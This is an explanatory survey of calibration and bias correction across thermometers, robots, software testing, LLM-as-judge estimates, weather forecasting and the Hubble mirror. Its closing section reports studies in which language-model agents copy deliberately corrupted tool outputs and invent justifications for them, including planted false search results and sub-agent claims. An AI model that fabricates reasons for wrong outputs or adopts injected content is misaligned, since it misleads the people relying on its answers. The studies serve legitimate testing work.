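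Rotation can also reveal a gain error, because a full circle is always 360 degrees. If a turntable completes a full circle in twelve equal turns but its scale shows 30.1 degrees for each, the readings add up to 361.2 degrees, which is 0.33 per cent too high. In *Characterization of a self-calibrating, high-precision, stacked-stage, vertical dual-axis goniometer*, Mendenhall, Henins and colleagues (2016) calibrated two rotating stages to within 0.1 arcsecond using a third stage that was stable but uncalibrated.

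A technician can swap two thermometers to find the difference between their offsets, even though rotating a thermometer does not reverse the sign of the temperature. Suppose one end of the cold store is at 3 °C and the other at 5 °C. Thermometer A reads 2 degrees high and B is accurate. With A at the cold end, both show 5, so the temperature seems even. After the swap, A shows 7 and B shows 3. The difference A − B is 0 before the swap and 4 after it. Its average, 2, is the difference between the two offsets, and half the change, also 2, is the real temperature difference between the ends. Blind calibration could not separate these two quantities. Swapping still cannot find the bias that the thermometers share, because if both read another 2 degrees high, A − B stays the same in both positions.

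### Robots that calibrate themselves by moving

An accelerometer at rest measures the effect of gravity, so a robot can check its accelerometer by reversal, turning itself upside down. If the sensor reads 9.91 metres per second squared upright and −9.71 upside down, its offset is the average of the two readings, 0.10. Half the difference between them is 9.81, which matches the known strength of gravity, so the gain is correct.

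Most robots have to calibrate while they work. A common setup pairs a camera with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The robot must estimate the inertial sensor's biases and gains, the camera's focal length, the relative position and angle of the two sensors, and any delay between their clocks. In *Online Self-Calibration for Visual-Inertial Navigation Systems*, Yang, Geneva and colleagues (2022) prove that all of these can be determined from the sensor readings if the robot moves and turns freely in every direction. Only the robot's absolute position and compass heading remain unknown, because shifting the robot and its surroundings together, or turning both about the vertical axis, would not change any reading.

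When the robot's motion is more restricted, it cannot determine other quantities, such as the distance between its camera and its inertial sensor. If the robot moves without turning, a camera mounted 5 centimetres from the inertial sensor follows the same path as one mounted 10 centimetres away, apart from a constant shift, which the robot can attribute to the positions of the objects it sees. If it turns by 30 degrees, the nearer camera moves 2.6 centimetres relative to the inertial sensor and the farther one moves 5.2, so the robot can estimate the distance from the images.

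| Motion | What the robot cannot determine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No turning | The camera's position relative to the inertial sensor | Every part of the robot follows a parallel path |
| Turning about one axis only | The camera's position along that axis | Points along the axis move in the same way |
| Constant forward speed and turning rate | The delay between the clocks, and the position along the axis | A late image looks like one from a slightly displaced and rotated camera |

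A wheeled robot on a flat floor turns only about its vertical axis, so it can't determine how far its camera sits above its inertial sensor, however long it drives. Driving it up a ramp would help by tilting it. Yang and colleagues describe a rarer case in which the camera points straight up and sees only a flat ceiling. The robot then can't determine the focal length under one common lens model, because a longer focal length has the same effect on the image as a lower ceiling.

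The simulations agreed with the proofs. With free motion, the calibration estimates converged close to the true values from six different starting guesses. When the robot turned about only one axis, the camera's position along that axis did not converge, and neither did three parameters of the rotation sensor. A robot that started with wrong parameters and did not correct them lost track of its position, while one that estimated them during free motion had an average position error of 0.16 to 0.19 metres, close to the 0.16 metres achieved with the true parameters.

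### Testing software without correct answers

A system can check a software tool by changing the tool's input in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this for programs whose outputs are hard to verify, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a particular way.

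One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. Checking that a route through a large network is the shortest may take as much work as finding it. But the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a, and if the route passes through b, the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to the total. They give a version of the program with a faulty line, and these checks expose the fault. For a program that solves simultaneous equations, they suggest swapping two equations, which should leave the solution unchanged.

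*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one such relation can check any number of automatically generated inputs, and reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used the method. A relation can detect only some kinds of error. The calculator stuck in radian mode passes the test that the sine of −30 is minus the sine of 30, and the test that the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1, because both rules hold in any unit of angle. It fails the test that the sine of 180 − 30 equals the sine of 30, returning −0.715 for 150 and −0.988 for 30, because 180 is half a turn only in degrees.

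### A multiplication tool that is always 5 per cent high

Suppose a tool that should multiply a by b returns 1.05ab instead. Let a ⊗ b be the tool's result, and assume the system can add correctly.

| Test | Results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity: 2 ⊗ 3 against 3 ⊗ 2 | 6.3 and 6.3 | Pass |
| Associativity: (2 ⊗ 3) ⊗ 4 against 2 ⊗ (3 ⊗ 4) | 26.46 and 26.46 | Pass |
| Distributivity: 2 ⊗ (3 + 4) against (2 ⊗ 3) + (2 ⊗ 4) | 14.7 and 14.7 | Pass |
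| Known value: 1 ⊗ 6 against 6 | 6.3 and 6 | Fail |
| Repeated addition: 3 ⊗ 4 against 4 + 4 + 4 | 12.6 and 12 | Fail |

The tool passes the three algebraic tests for every choice of numbers, because it performs ordinary multiplication in another unit. Imagine a new unit in which every quantity has a number 1.05 times as large. The inputs 2 and 3 become 2.1 and 3.15, their ordinary product is 6.615, and dividing by 1.05 to convert back gives 6.3, the tool's answer. In general, if u(x) = 1.05x, then

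u(a ⊗ b) = 1.05 × 1.05ab = u(a) × u(b)

u(a + b) = u(a) + u(b)

Any law of ordinary arithmetic that uses only multiplication, addition and unspecified numbers therefore also holds for the tool. This includes the law that multiplying by some number leaves all others unchanged, because 0.952 (1/1.05) does this under ⊗. To expose the error, the system has to compare that number with its correct value, 1.

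Some known values can't reveal a bias. A multiplication tool that inflates every product by 5 per cent still correctly returns 0 for 0 × 6. Checking 3 × 4 by adding three fours does reveal the error, because addition doesn't use the faulty multiplication. Division by an independent tool would also reveal it, since the multiplication tool returns 6.3 for 2 × 3, and 6.3 divided by 3 is 2.1, not 2. But a division tool with the matching distortion, which returned a/(1.05b), would give exactly 2 and hide the error.

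The algebraic tests can still detect other biases. If the tool added 1 to every product, (2 ⊗ 3) ⊗ 4 would be 29 but 2 ⊗ (3 ⊗ 4) would be 27. One product with a known non-zero answer is enough to detect the 5 per cent error, because the error is the same percentage for every input. A tool that is wrong only on some inputs needs a sample of such known-answer tests, which a later section covers.

### Relations that a correct planning model must obey

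A similar scale error appears in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026), a study of language models that turn written planning problems into mathematical models. A program called a solver then uses the mathematical model to find the cheapest or most profitable plan. Li and Hai test each mathematical model by changing the numbers in the problem and solving it again. For instance, raising a budget should never make the best plan worse, and in many problems a demand of zero should cost nothing. They introduced single errors into 326 correct models, producing 6,947 faulty versions. The table shows the share the tests caught for several types of error, with and without a human-written statement of the problem's structure.

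| Error | Caught with the statement | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| A limit in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A missing constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Two items' numbers exchanged in one constraint | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| The whole objective (the cost or profit) doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |

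Across all the faulty versions, the tests caught 44.5 per cent with the statement and 29.2 per cent without it. The second figure is closer to the rate an AI system could get in use. Without the statement, the tests catch no missing constraints, because the faulty model is the only record of which constraints should exist.

Almost all the detections of a number multiplied by 10 came from a test that swaps two inputs, much like swapping two thermometers. Suppose a plan needs one trip, by either a van that costs 10 or a truck that costs 20, and the two differ only in price. The lowest cost is 10, and it should stay 10 if the van and the truck exchange prices. A faulty model that multiplies the van's price by 10 gives 20 before the exchange and 10 after it, so the test detects the error. If the model multiplies both prices by 10, it gives 100 both times and the test misses the error.

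Li and Hai prove that no test of this kind can detect a uniform rescaling of the objective. They call the error harmless because the same plan remains the best one. This is true if the system uses only the plan. If it also compares the reported cost with a budget, a doubled cost could make it reject a plan that is within budget.

The tests raised no false alarms on the 326 correct models, whereas an earlier method that looks for unusually small responses flagged 54.9 per cent of them. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the system knows the role of each number in the problem. When a language model extracted the roles from the text, the tests flagged 155 candidate models whose optimal value was correct, and about three-quarters of those flags came from misread roles. The main alternative, asking another language model to judge the candidate, catches more faulty models but offers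 no such guarantee. On a mixed set of 132 faulty and 60 correct models, DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 91.7 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly rejected 20 per cent of the correct ones, while the tests caught 47.7 per cent of the faulty ones and rejected none of the correct ones.

### Rewording questions to language models

Relations for text are less exact. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier work and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. Most of the relations require the same answer after a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase, a typing mistake or an irrelevant extra sentence. The models broke the relation in 18 per cent of about 560,000 tests.

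Cho and colleagues also had the correct answers to the original questions, so they could count the wrong answers that the relations missed. In about 10 per cent of cases, the original answer was wrong and the test found a violation, but in about 27 per cent, the answer was wrong and the test passed. A single relation therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. The share was lower in question answering, where wrong answers were flagged in 3 per cent of cases and missed in 21 per cent. Several relations together would catch more, but no relation that requires an unchanged answer can catch a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

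Many violations are also false alarms. The researchers examined 967 by hand and judged 62 per cent to be genuine faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was a change that altered the input's meaning too much or too little. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. The relation itself may also be wrong for the task. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), for example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a model labels a text positive or negative. That is reasonable for a label, but Cho and colleagues note that changing "great" to "superb" may rightly raise a numerical score.

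### Pointing through prisms

People also use movement to recalibrate their senses. Prism glasses can shift everything a person sees to the right. Someone wearing them who points quickly at an object misses to the right at first, then becomes accurate over tens of attempts. When the glasses come off, the person misses to the left. Psychologists call this error the aftereffect and use it to measure how far the person's pointing has been recalibrated.

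Gaveau, Prablanc and colleagues (2014), in *Visuomotor adaptation needs a validation of prediction error by feedback error*, tested which feedback drives the change. They tested ten people and excluded one from the analysis as an outlier. The prisms shifted the view by up to about 14 degrees, or 142 millimetres at the target's distance, in six steps too small for the subjects to notice. The subjects made ten pointing movements at each step. Before and after, they pointed at four targets without prisms and without seeing their hands.

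Each subject took part in two conditions, two weeks apart. In the first, the subject pointed at a lit target in the dark, and a light then showed the hand and the target together for half a second to a second. In the second, the subject saw the hand only while it moved, against a black background with no target. The first condition produced an average aftereffect of 47.6 millimetres, about a third of the final shift, and the second produced none.

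The prisms displaced the hand and the target equally in the subject's view, so the shift cancelled out of the visible gap between them, as the thermometers' shared offset did. But the subject had aimed at the target's displaced image, so the gap revealed a mismatch between eye and arm. The subject could not tell from the gap whether the eye or the arm was at fault, but did not need to know this to point accurately. Without a target, the subject could compare the moving hand only with where it was expected to appear. In Richard Held's influential theory, this comparison drives adaptation. The result counts against the comparison being enough to cause adaptation by itself, at least for brief views and gradual shifts that people do not notice, though the experiment had only nine subjects. An earlier experiment without a target did find an aftereffect, but two vertical lines were visible in the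 background, and Gaveau and colleagues suggest that its subjects used them as landmarks.

Recalibration was also incomplete. By the last step, the subjects' pointing errors had settled at about 9 millimetres, so they were compensating for more than 130 of the 142 millimetres. Yet when the prisms came off, the first aftereffect was only 61 millimetres. *Simulated prism exposure in immersed virtual reality produces larger prismatic after-effects* puts the usual aftereffect at about 40 per cent of the shift and describes the reason as unresolved.

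A person may not always need to move. In *Seeing Your Error Alters My Pointing*, healthy subjects watched someone else repeatedly point too far to the right. Afterwards, their own estimates of where the middle of their body was had shifted to the left.

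## Correcting bias with a small number of trusted checks

A single reading in melting ice can correct all three thermometers in the cold store, even though ten thousand readings of the air could not. If one thermometer shows 2.03 degrees in the ice instead of 0, the system can subtract about 2 degrees from all three, because they are already known to agree. This works only if the error is the same at every temperature.

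### How many checks are enough

A check subtracts a trusted value from a reading, which leaves the offset plus random error, b + e. The average of n independent checks lies within 1.96σ/√n of the true offset 95 per cent of the time. Fixing the offset to within E therefore takes

n = (1.96σ/E)²

checks. The thermometers have a σ of 0.05 degree, so one reading in ice gives the offset to within 0.1. Tools can need many more checks. Suppose a tool predicts delivery times, and its errors vary from parcel to parcel with a standard deviation of 1 day around an unknown average. Finding that average to within 0.2 day takes about 96 parcels with known delivery times, and finding it to within 0.1 takes 384.

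Two trusted values determine both gain and offset, but the gain is more accurate when the values are far apart. With a σ of 0.05 °C, readings at 0 and 20 °C give the gain with a typical error of 0.0035. Readings at 2 and 4 °C make that error ten times as large, which would put a later reading at −20 °C off by about 0.8 °C.

When outputs are either right or wrong, the system can use known-answer tests, which check a tool on inputs whose correct outputs the system already knows. A tool that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 tests, this probability is 5 per cent when p is 0.0099, so passing all 300 puts the error rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence level, passing all of 30 tests puts it below 9.5 per cent, and ruling out an error rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without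 a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Both calculations assume that the checks are a random sample of the tool's actual work. If the system checks only the parcels that customers complained about, it will overestimate the delays. A random sample can also contain too few cases of an important kind. If a tenth of the system's questions concern dates before 1900, about 30 of the 300 tests will too, so the limit for those questions is about 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

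The calculations also hold only if the fault stays the same between checks. A thermometer that drifts by half a degree a month exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 degree after six days. If a search tool fails for whole days at a time, 300 tests in one afternoon reveal little about other days. Spreading the tests out helps, but detection is still slow. Suppose an update makes a tool wrong on 5 per cent of inputs and the system inserts one known-answer test in every hundred calls. On average, it will take 20 tests to detect a failure, by which time the tool will have given about 100 wrong outputs.

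### Adding the average error

Checking every output of a tool would make the tool pointless. But a system that needs only an average, such as the share of answers that are correct, can combine many unchecked outputs with a few checked ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

estimate = average of all outputs + average of (true value − output) in the checked sample

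Suppose a language model judges 10,000 answers and passes 72 per cent of them. People then check 200 answers chosen at random and find that the model passed 20 wrong ones and rejected 4 right ones. The average of true value minus output is (4 − 20)/200 = −0.08, so the corrected share of right answers is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the checked sample. The 200 differences have a variance of 0.114, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.05. Using only the share of the 200 answers that people marked correct, without the judge, would also give 0.64, but with an interval of ±0.07. People would have to check nearly 400 answers to match the precision of the combined estimate without the judge.

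A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimate = Y + λ(p − p′)

where Y is the share of correct answers in the checked sample, p′ is the judge's pass rate on that sample and p is its pass rate on everything else. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance. In the example the best λ is about 0.79, and for a judge that guesses, it is 0, which leaves only the human labels.

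The saving in trusted labels is limited for the models people most want to evaluate. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites an earlier result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, such corrections can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

### Correcting a pass rate with known error rates

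Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published another correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the probability that it passes a right answer, and its specificity q₀, the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If a share θ of answers is right, the judge's pass rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

because it passes some right answers and some wrong ones. Solving for θ gives

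θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way for language-model judges. With a pass rate of 0.60, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, θ is 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes about 438 of the 462 right ones and 162 of the 538 wrong ones, for a total of 600. A reader who treated the pass rate as the share of right answers would wrongly conclude that most answers were right.

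The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction removes bias at the cost of a wider interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²

where n is the number of unchecked answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers used to measure the judge's error rates. With 1,000 unchecked answers and 100 checked ones of each kind, the estimate in the example is 0.46 ± 0.09. An unlimited number of unchecked answers would reduce the 0.09 only to 0.08. Choosing the checks more carefully also helps a little. The specificity is the less certain of the two rates here, so checking 142 wrong answers and 58 right ones narrows the interval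 slightly, to ±0.088. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot sample to find a good split.

In simulations with 1,000 unchecked answers, 200 checked ones and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95 per cent of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbot answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rates of six models in 95 to 99 per cent of trials. But these intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

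Sometimes using the judge does not improve the estimate. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers in the example and counted the right ones, the interval would be ±0.07, narrower than the corrected judge could achieve even with unlimited answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers and with unlimited unchecked answers, the corrected estimate can beat the simple count only if the judge's accuracy exceeds about 85 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, it does so when the true share of right answers is between about 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for beating the simple count, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-mini met it.

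The judges' error rates, estimated from their agreement, could replace the human labels in the formula, but any mistakes the judges share would then carry over into the corrected result.

### When the checks come from somewhere else

Labels are expensive, so developers often reuse an old checked set to correct results on new outputs. Adding the average error assumes that this average is the same in both sets, while the Rogan–Gladen formula assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same. The table shows both corrections for the judge in the example, where the true share of right answers is 0.46, and leaves out sampling error.

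| Checked set | Average error found | Adding the average error | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the same outputs | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Easier questions, 80% answered rightly | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions, 20% answered rightly | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same share right, but mistakes easier to spot (specificity 0.90) | −0.03 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Lee and colleagues found the pattern in the second and third rows in simulations that held the true accuracy at 0.5 and varied the accuracy in the checked set from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, because its formula ignores the share of right answers among the checks. Ignoring that share also explains part of the wider interval, since the share is useful information when the checks are a random sample, though it is misleading when they are not.

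The last row is more worrying, because a judge's error rates often depend on whose answers it judges. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
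|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate checks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the result worse than no correction, and the resulting interval excludes the right answer. To see why, suppose two models are each right 60 per cent of the time, and the judge passes 90 per cent of right answers from either. It also passes 30 per cent of the first model's wrong answers and 50 per cent of the second's, because the second's are more plausible. The pass rates are then 66 and 74 per cent, which gives the second model a false lead of 8 points. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60 and 73 per cent, which increases the false lead to 13 points.

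PPI++ with separate checks for each model was the only method in the table to get the direction right, but it exaggerated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them as a warning sign. However, a shared correction can fail even when that difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared Rogan–Gladen correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with high confidence.

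These results favour drawing the checks at random from the same outputs that are being averaged. Adding the average error then requires no assumption about how the judge behaves on other outputs. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when such a sample is impossible and the judge's error rates have already been shown to be stable.

### Anchors in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters face the same problem, with a mathematical model in place of the human labels. A forecasting centre repeatedly combines a short forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasters call this estimate the analysis, and the next forecast starts from it. Many of the observations are satellite measurements of radiation from the atmosphere, called radiances, and their biases change with the instrument and the conditions.

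Variational bias correction estimates the state of the atmosphere and the satellites' biases together. Eyre (2023) traces it to work by Derber and Wu in 1998 and by Dee in 2004 and 2005. Francis, Fowler and Lawless write its basic equation as

y = h(x) + c(x, β)

where y is the observation, x is the state, h(x) is what an unbiased instrument would measure in that state, and c is a correction with adjustable coefficients β.

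In the simplest case, x is one temperature and β is a fixed offset. Let f be the forecast, y the satellite reading and z a reading from a weather balloon, which the system leaves uncorrected. The method chooses x and β to minimise

(x − f)²/σ_f² + (z − x)²/σ_z² + (y − x − β)²/σ_y²

where each σ is the typical random error of that source. Whatever x is, setting β to y − x makes the last term zero. The satellite reading therefore has no influence on x, which becomes a weighted average of the forecast and the balloon reading.

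Suppose the air is at 10 °C, the forecast is 11, the satellite shows 13 and the balloon shows 10. Without the balloon, the estimated temperature x is 11 and the estimated satellite bias β is 2. The corrected satellite reading is then 11, which matches the forecast but is also 1 °C too high. If the balloon has a fifth of the forecast's weight, x falls to 10.83 and β rises to 2.17. With equal weights, x is 10.5 and β is 2.5, still below the satellite's true bias of 3.

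Real systems apply one set of coefficients to many readings, so the satellites still show where the air is warmer or colder. The forecast and the balloons set the overall level of the satellite readings, much as the thermometers' shared offset in blind calibration depended on the choice of reference.

Forecasters call trusted, uncorrected observations anchors. *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems* (Eyre, 2016) studies their role using a one-variable system like this one. When the model is biased, correcting a larger share of the observations pulls the analysis away from the anchors. An older type of scheme calculates the correction against the forecast instead of the analysis. In the example, the satellite reading would again become 11, but the system would then treat it as new evidence. If the satellite had four times the balloon's weight, the analysis would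 rise from 10.83 to 10.9.

Dee states in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation* that when there is no true reference, no general method can separate the observations' biases from the model's without independent assumptions about those biases. He allows that attributing the bias to the model is sometimes reasonable, for instance when several independent observing systems all differ from the model in a similar way and a known defect in the model would explain the difference.

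Good observations do not fully correct a biased model either. *Bias and data assimilation* illustrates this with a biased model that takes in unbiased observations. The average error is 0.21 at one observing frequency and 0.11 at another. If the number of observations changed over time, a climate record made this way could show a change in climate that never happened.

In tests with a real forecasting system, variational bias correction significantly reduced the mismatch with radiosondes, the instruments that weather balloons carry. According to *The importance of the timing of anchor observations in 4D variational bias* (Fowler, 2025), radiosondes are among the most important anchors, along with measurements of how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. But radiosondes mostly sample the air over populated regions. In the simplified simulations in *The effective use of anchor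 observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, 2023), anchors helped only if the model's bias was similar where the anchors and the satellites measured. A balloon over Europe may therefore do little to correct a satellite's readings over the Southern Ocean if the model has a different bias there.

Oceanographers use anchors more directly. *Variational bias correction of satellite oceanographic measurements incorporating observations of the bias* describes a system that also uses the differences between biased and trusted measurements. In the weather example, that difference would be 13 − 10 = 3, which the forecast had obscured. For sea-surface temperature, the trusted measurements come from drifting buoys and some infrared satellite data. According to the paper, the method assumes that any bias in the ocean model is already negligible.

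### Independence and traceability

If a sensor has an offset b and the reference has an offset r, a check measures b − r, and repeating it does not separate the two. A reference is independent to the extent that its error and the sensor's have no causes in common. A reference from a different maker can still share the sensor's error if both makers calibrated against the same faulty bath. Similarly, people who label answers after seeing the judge's verdict are not fully independent of the judge, and a balloon reading that someone has adjusted to fit the forecast is not fully independent of the forecast.

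A reference can be independent of the tool and still contain errors. If 1 per cent of the answers in an answer key are wrong, a perfect tool will fail about 3 of 300 known-answer tests. A tool that copied its answers from the same source as the key will pass those tests by giving the same wrong answers.

Traceability supplies the missing information about r. JCGM's vocabulary defines a result as traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a stated reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. Suppose a national laboratory's standard has a standard uncertainty of 0.002 degree, a commercial laboratory's comparison with it adds 0.01, a portable thermometer adds 0.05, and the comparison in the cold store adds another 0.05. If the errors are independent, the squares of these uncertainties add, giving a total uncertainty of about 0.07 degree. The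 system can use this total to decide how far to trust the check, and better national standards would not noticeably reduce it.

The documents can also reveal a lack of independence. If the certificates for two thermometers trace back to the same calibration bath on the same day, the thermometers may share an error. A comparable record for an answer key would list who determined each answer, what source they used, and how often that procedure makes mistakes. A calibration chain is only as reliable as the work at each link, and a reference that everyone calls certified may never have had an independent check.

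### The Hubble mirror

Two months after NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990, its managers announced that it could not focus properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board under Lew Allen, traced the fault to a reference instrument. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the 2.4-metre main mirror very precisely into the wrong shape.

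The mirror's correct shape was not part of a sphere, and mirrors like this are hard to test. Opticians therefore used a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped mirror look spherical in the test. Perkin-Elmer built a new type from two small mirrors and a lens, and relied on it both to guide the polishing and to verify the result. The finished mirror matched the shape set by this instrument to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, better than the contract required. But the lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, and its position had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre. This caused an error in the mirror of about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the tolerance.

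The board thought a technician had most likely measured to the wrong surface. To set the spacing, technicians reflected light off the end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a small hole covered that end, and some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away, so the light apparently bounced off the cap instead. The adjustment screws then could not move the lens far enough, so technicians added spacers. Nobody measured the spacing again after the original assembly, and the longest rod no longer fitted once the instrument was complete.

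Two other instruments revealed the error before launch. An inverse null corrector, which imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror to test the main null corrector directly, showed a distortion that should not have been there. A null corrector made only of lenses, which Perkin-Elmer used to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre, showed the same kind of distortion in the finished mirror. Staff attributed both results to faults in these instruments, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported Allen's account that senior staff had dismissed the data for that reason.

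Engineers regarded the main null corrector as "certified" and the other two instruments as "uncertified". The board found no definition of these terms and no record that anyone had certified the main corrector. It calculated that the inverse null corrector was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength and the all-lens corrector to 0.02. Neither met the standard of 0.01 that Perkin-Elmer wanted for the final shape, but both could easily detect an error of 0.4 wavelengths. A check has to be accurate enough to reveal the errors that matter, which may be much larger than the smallest error the main instrument can measure.

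The two warnings were also stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the trusted instrument had a 1 per cent chance of a gross fault and each of the others had a 10 per cent chance. If the trusted instrument was sound, both others had to be faulty, which has a probability of 1 per cent if their faults are independent. Their faults also had to produce the same error. If that happens one time in ten, the probability falls to 0.1 per cent, so a fault in the trusted instrument is about ten times as likely as two matching faults in the others. A majority vote relies on the same reasoning, which works better here than for the frozen Airbus sensors because the two instruments had different designs.

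At NASA's direction, Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror and tested it with two null correctors of a different design. The board had every reason to believe that this mirror had the right shape, but nobody used it or its test equipment to check Perkin-Elmer's mirror. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself, but the board concluded that a much less demanding test could have found an error this large.

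## How language-model agents respond to wrong tool outputs

Staff at Perkin-Elmer had two warnings that their trusted instrument was wrong, and they explained both away. Language-model agents can face a similar choice. They work in steps, choosing a tool, reading its output and deciding what to do next. A tool that crashes usually sends an error message. If a tool returns a wrong answer in the normal format, the agent can notice only by comparing it with something else, such as another tool's output or what the model learned in training.

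### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5, along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or reversed the sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. Accuracy fell as much as 47 percentage points below the models' best results without a calculator. The models often copied the wrong output and invented a justification for it.

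A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent and Command-R+'s from 60 to 84, but GPT-4's only from 86 to 89. Sun and colleagues also added a confidence score to each output, but they calculated it from the difference between the output and the correct answer, so no real calculator could supply it.

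The models were better at noticing errors than at overriding them. With no disclaimer or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 solved 23 per cent of the problems when the calculator was wrong. But when it only had to accept or reject outputs, half of which were correct, it made the right choice 79 per cent of the time. Whether a model rejected an output depended more on how many characters were wrong than on the size of the numerical error. An offset that turns 2.0 °C into 4.0 °C changes one character, so it might be hard to spot.

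The same study also used two tools that made their own mistakes: an object detector and an action planner for a simulated household robot. Given the robot's view, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified each output as acceptable or not. Their best F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 69 out of 100 for the detector and 65 for the planner.

### Fourteen models and three tools

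All these models are now old. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 newer ones:

- Qwen3 235B and 30B, each with and without a thinking mode
- Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite
- Gemma 4 31B and 12B
- GPT-5.4 mini and nano
- GPT-OSS 120B and 20B
- DeepSeek V4 Flash
- Muse Glimmer 30B

Each model used three tools. The first was a web search for 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The second was a sub-agent, a separate language model that summarised documents and added one false claim to each summary. The third was a code executor for 300 arithmetic problems. It multiplied every number in its output by a factor, which typically made the number about 10 per cent too large or too small, and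 it reversed the sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of final answers that contain the wrong content, counting only cases where the tool returned it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
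| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

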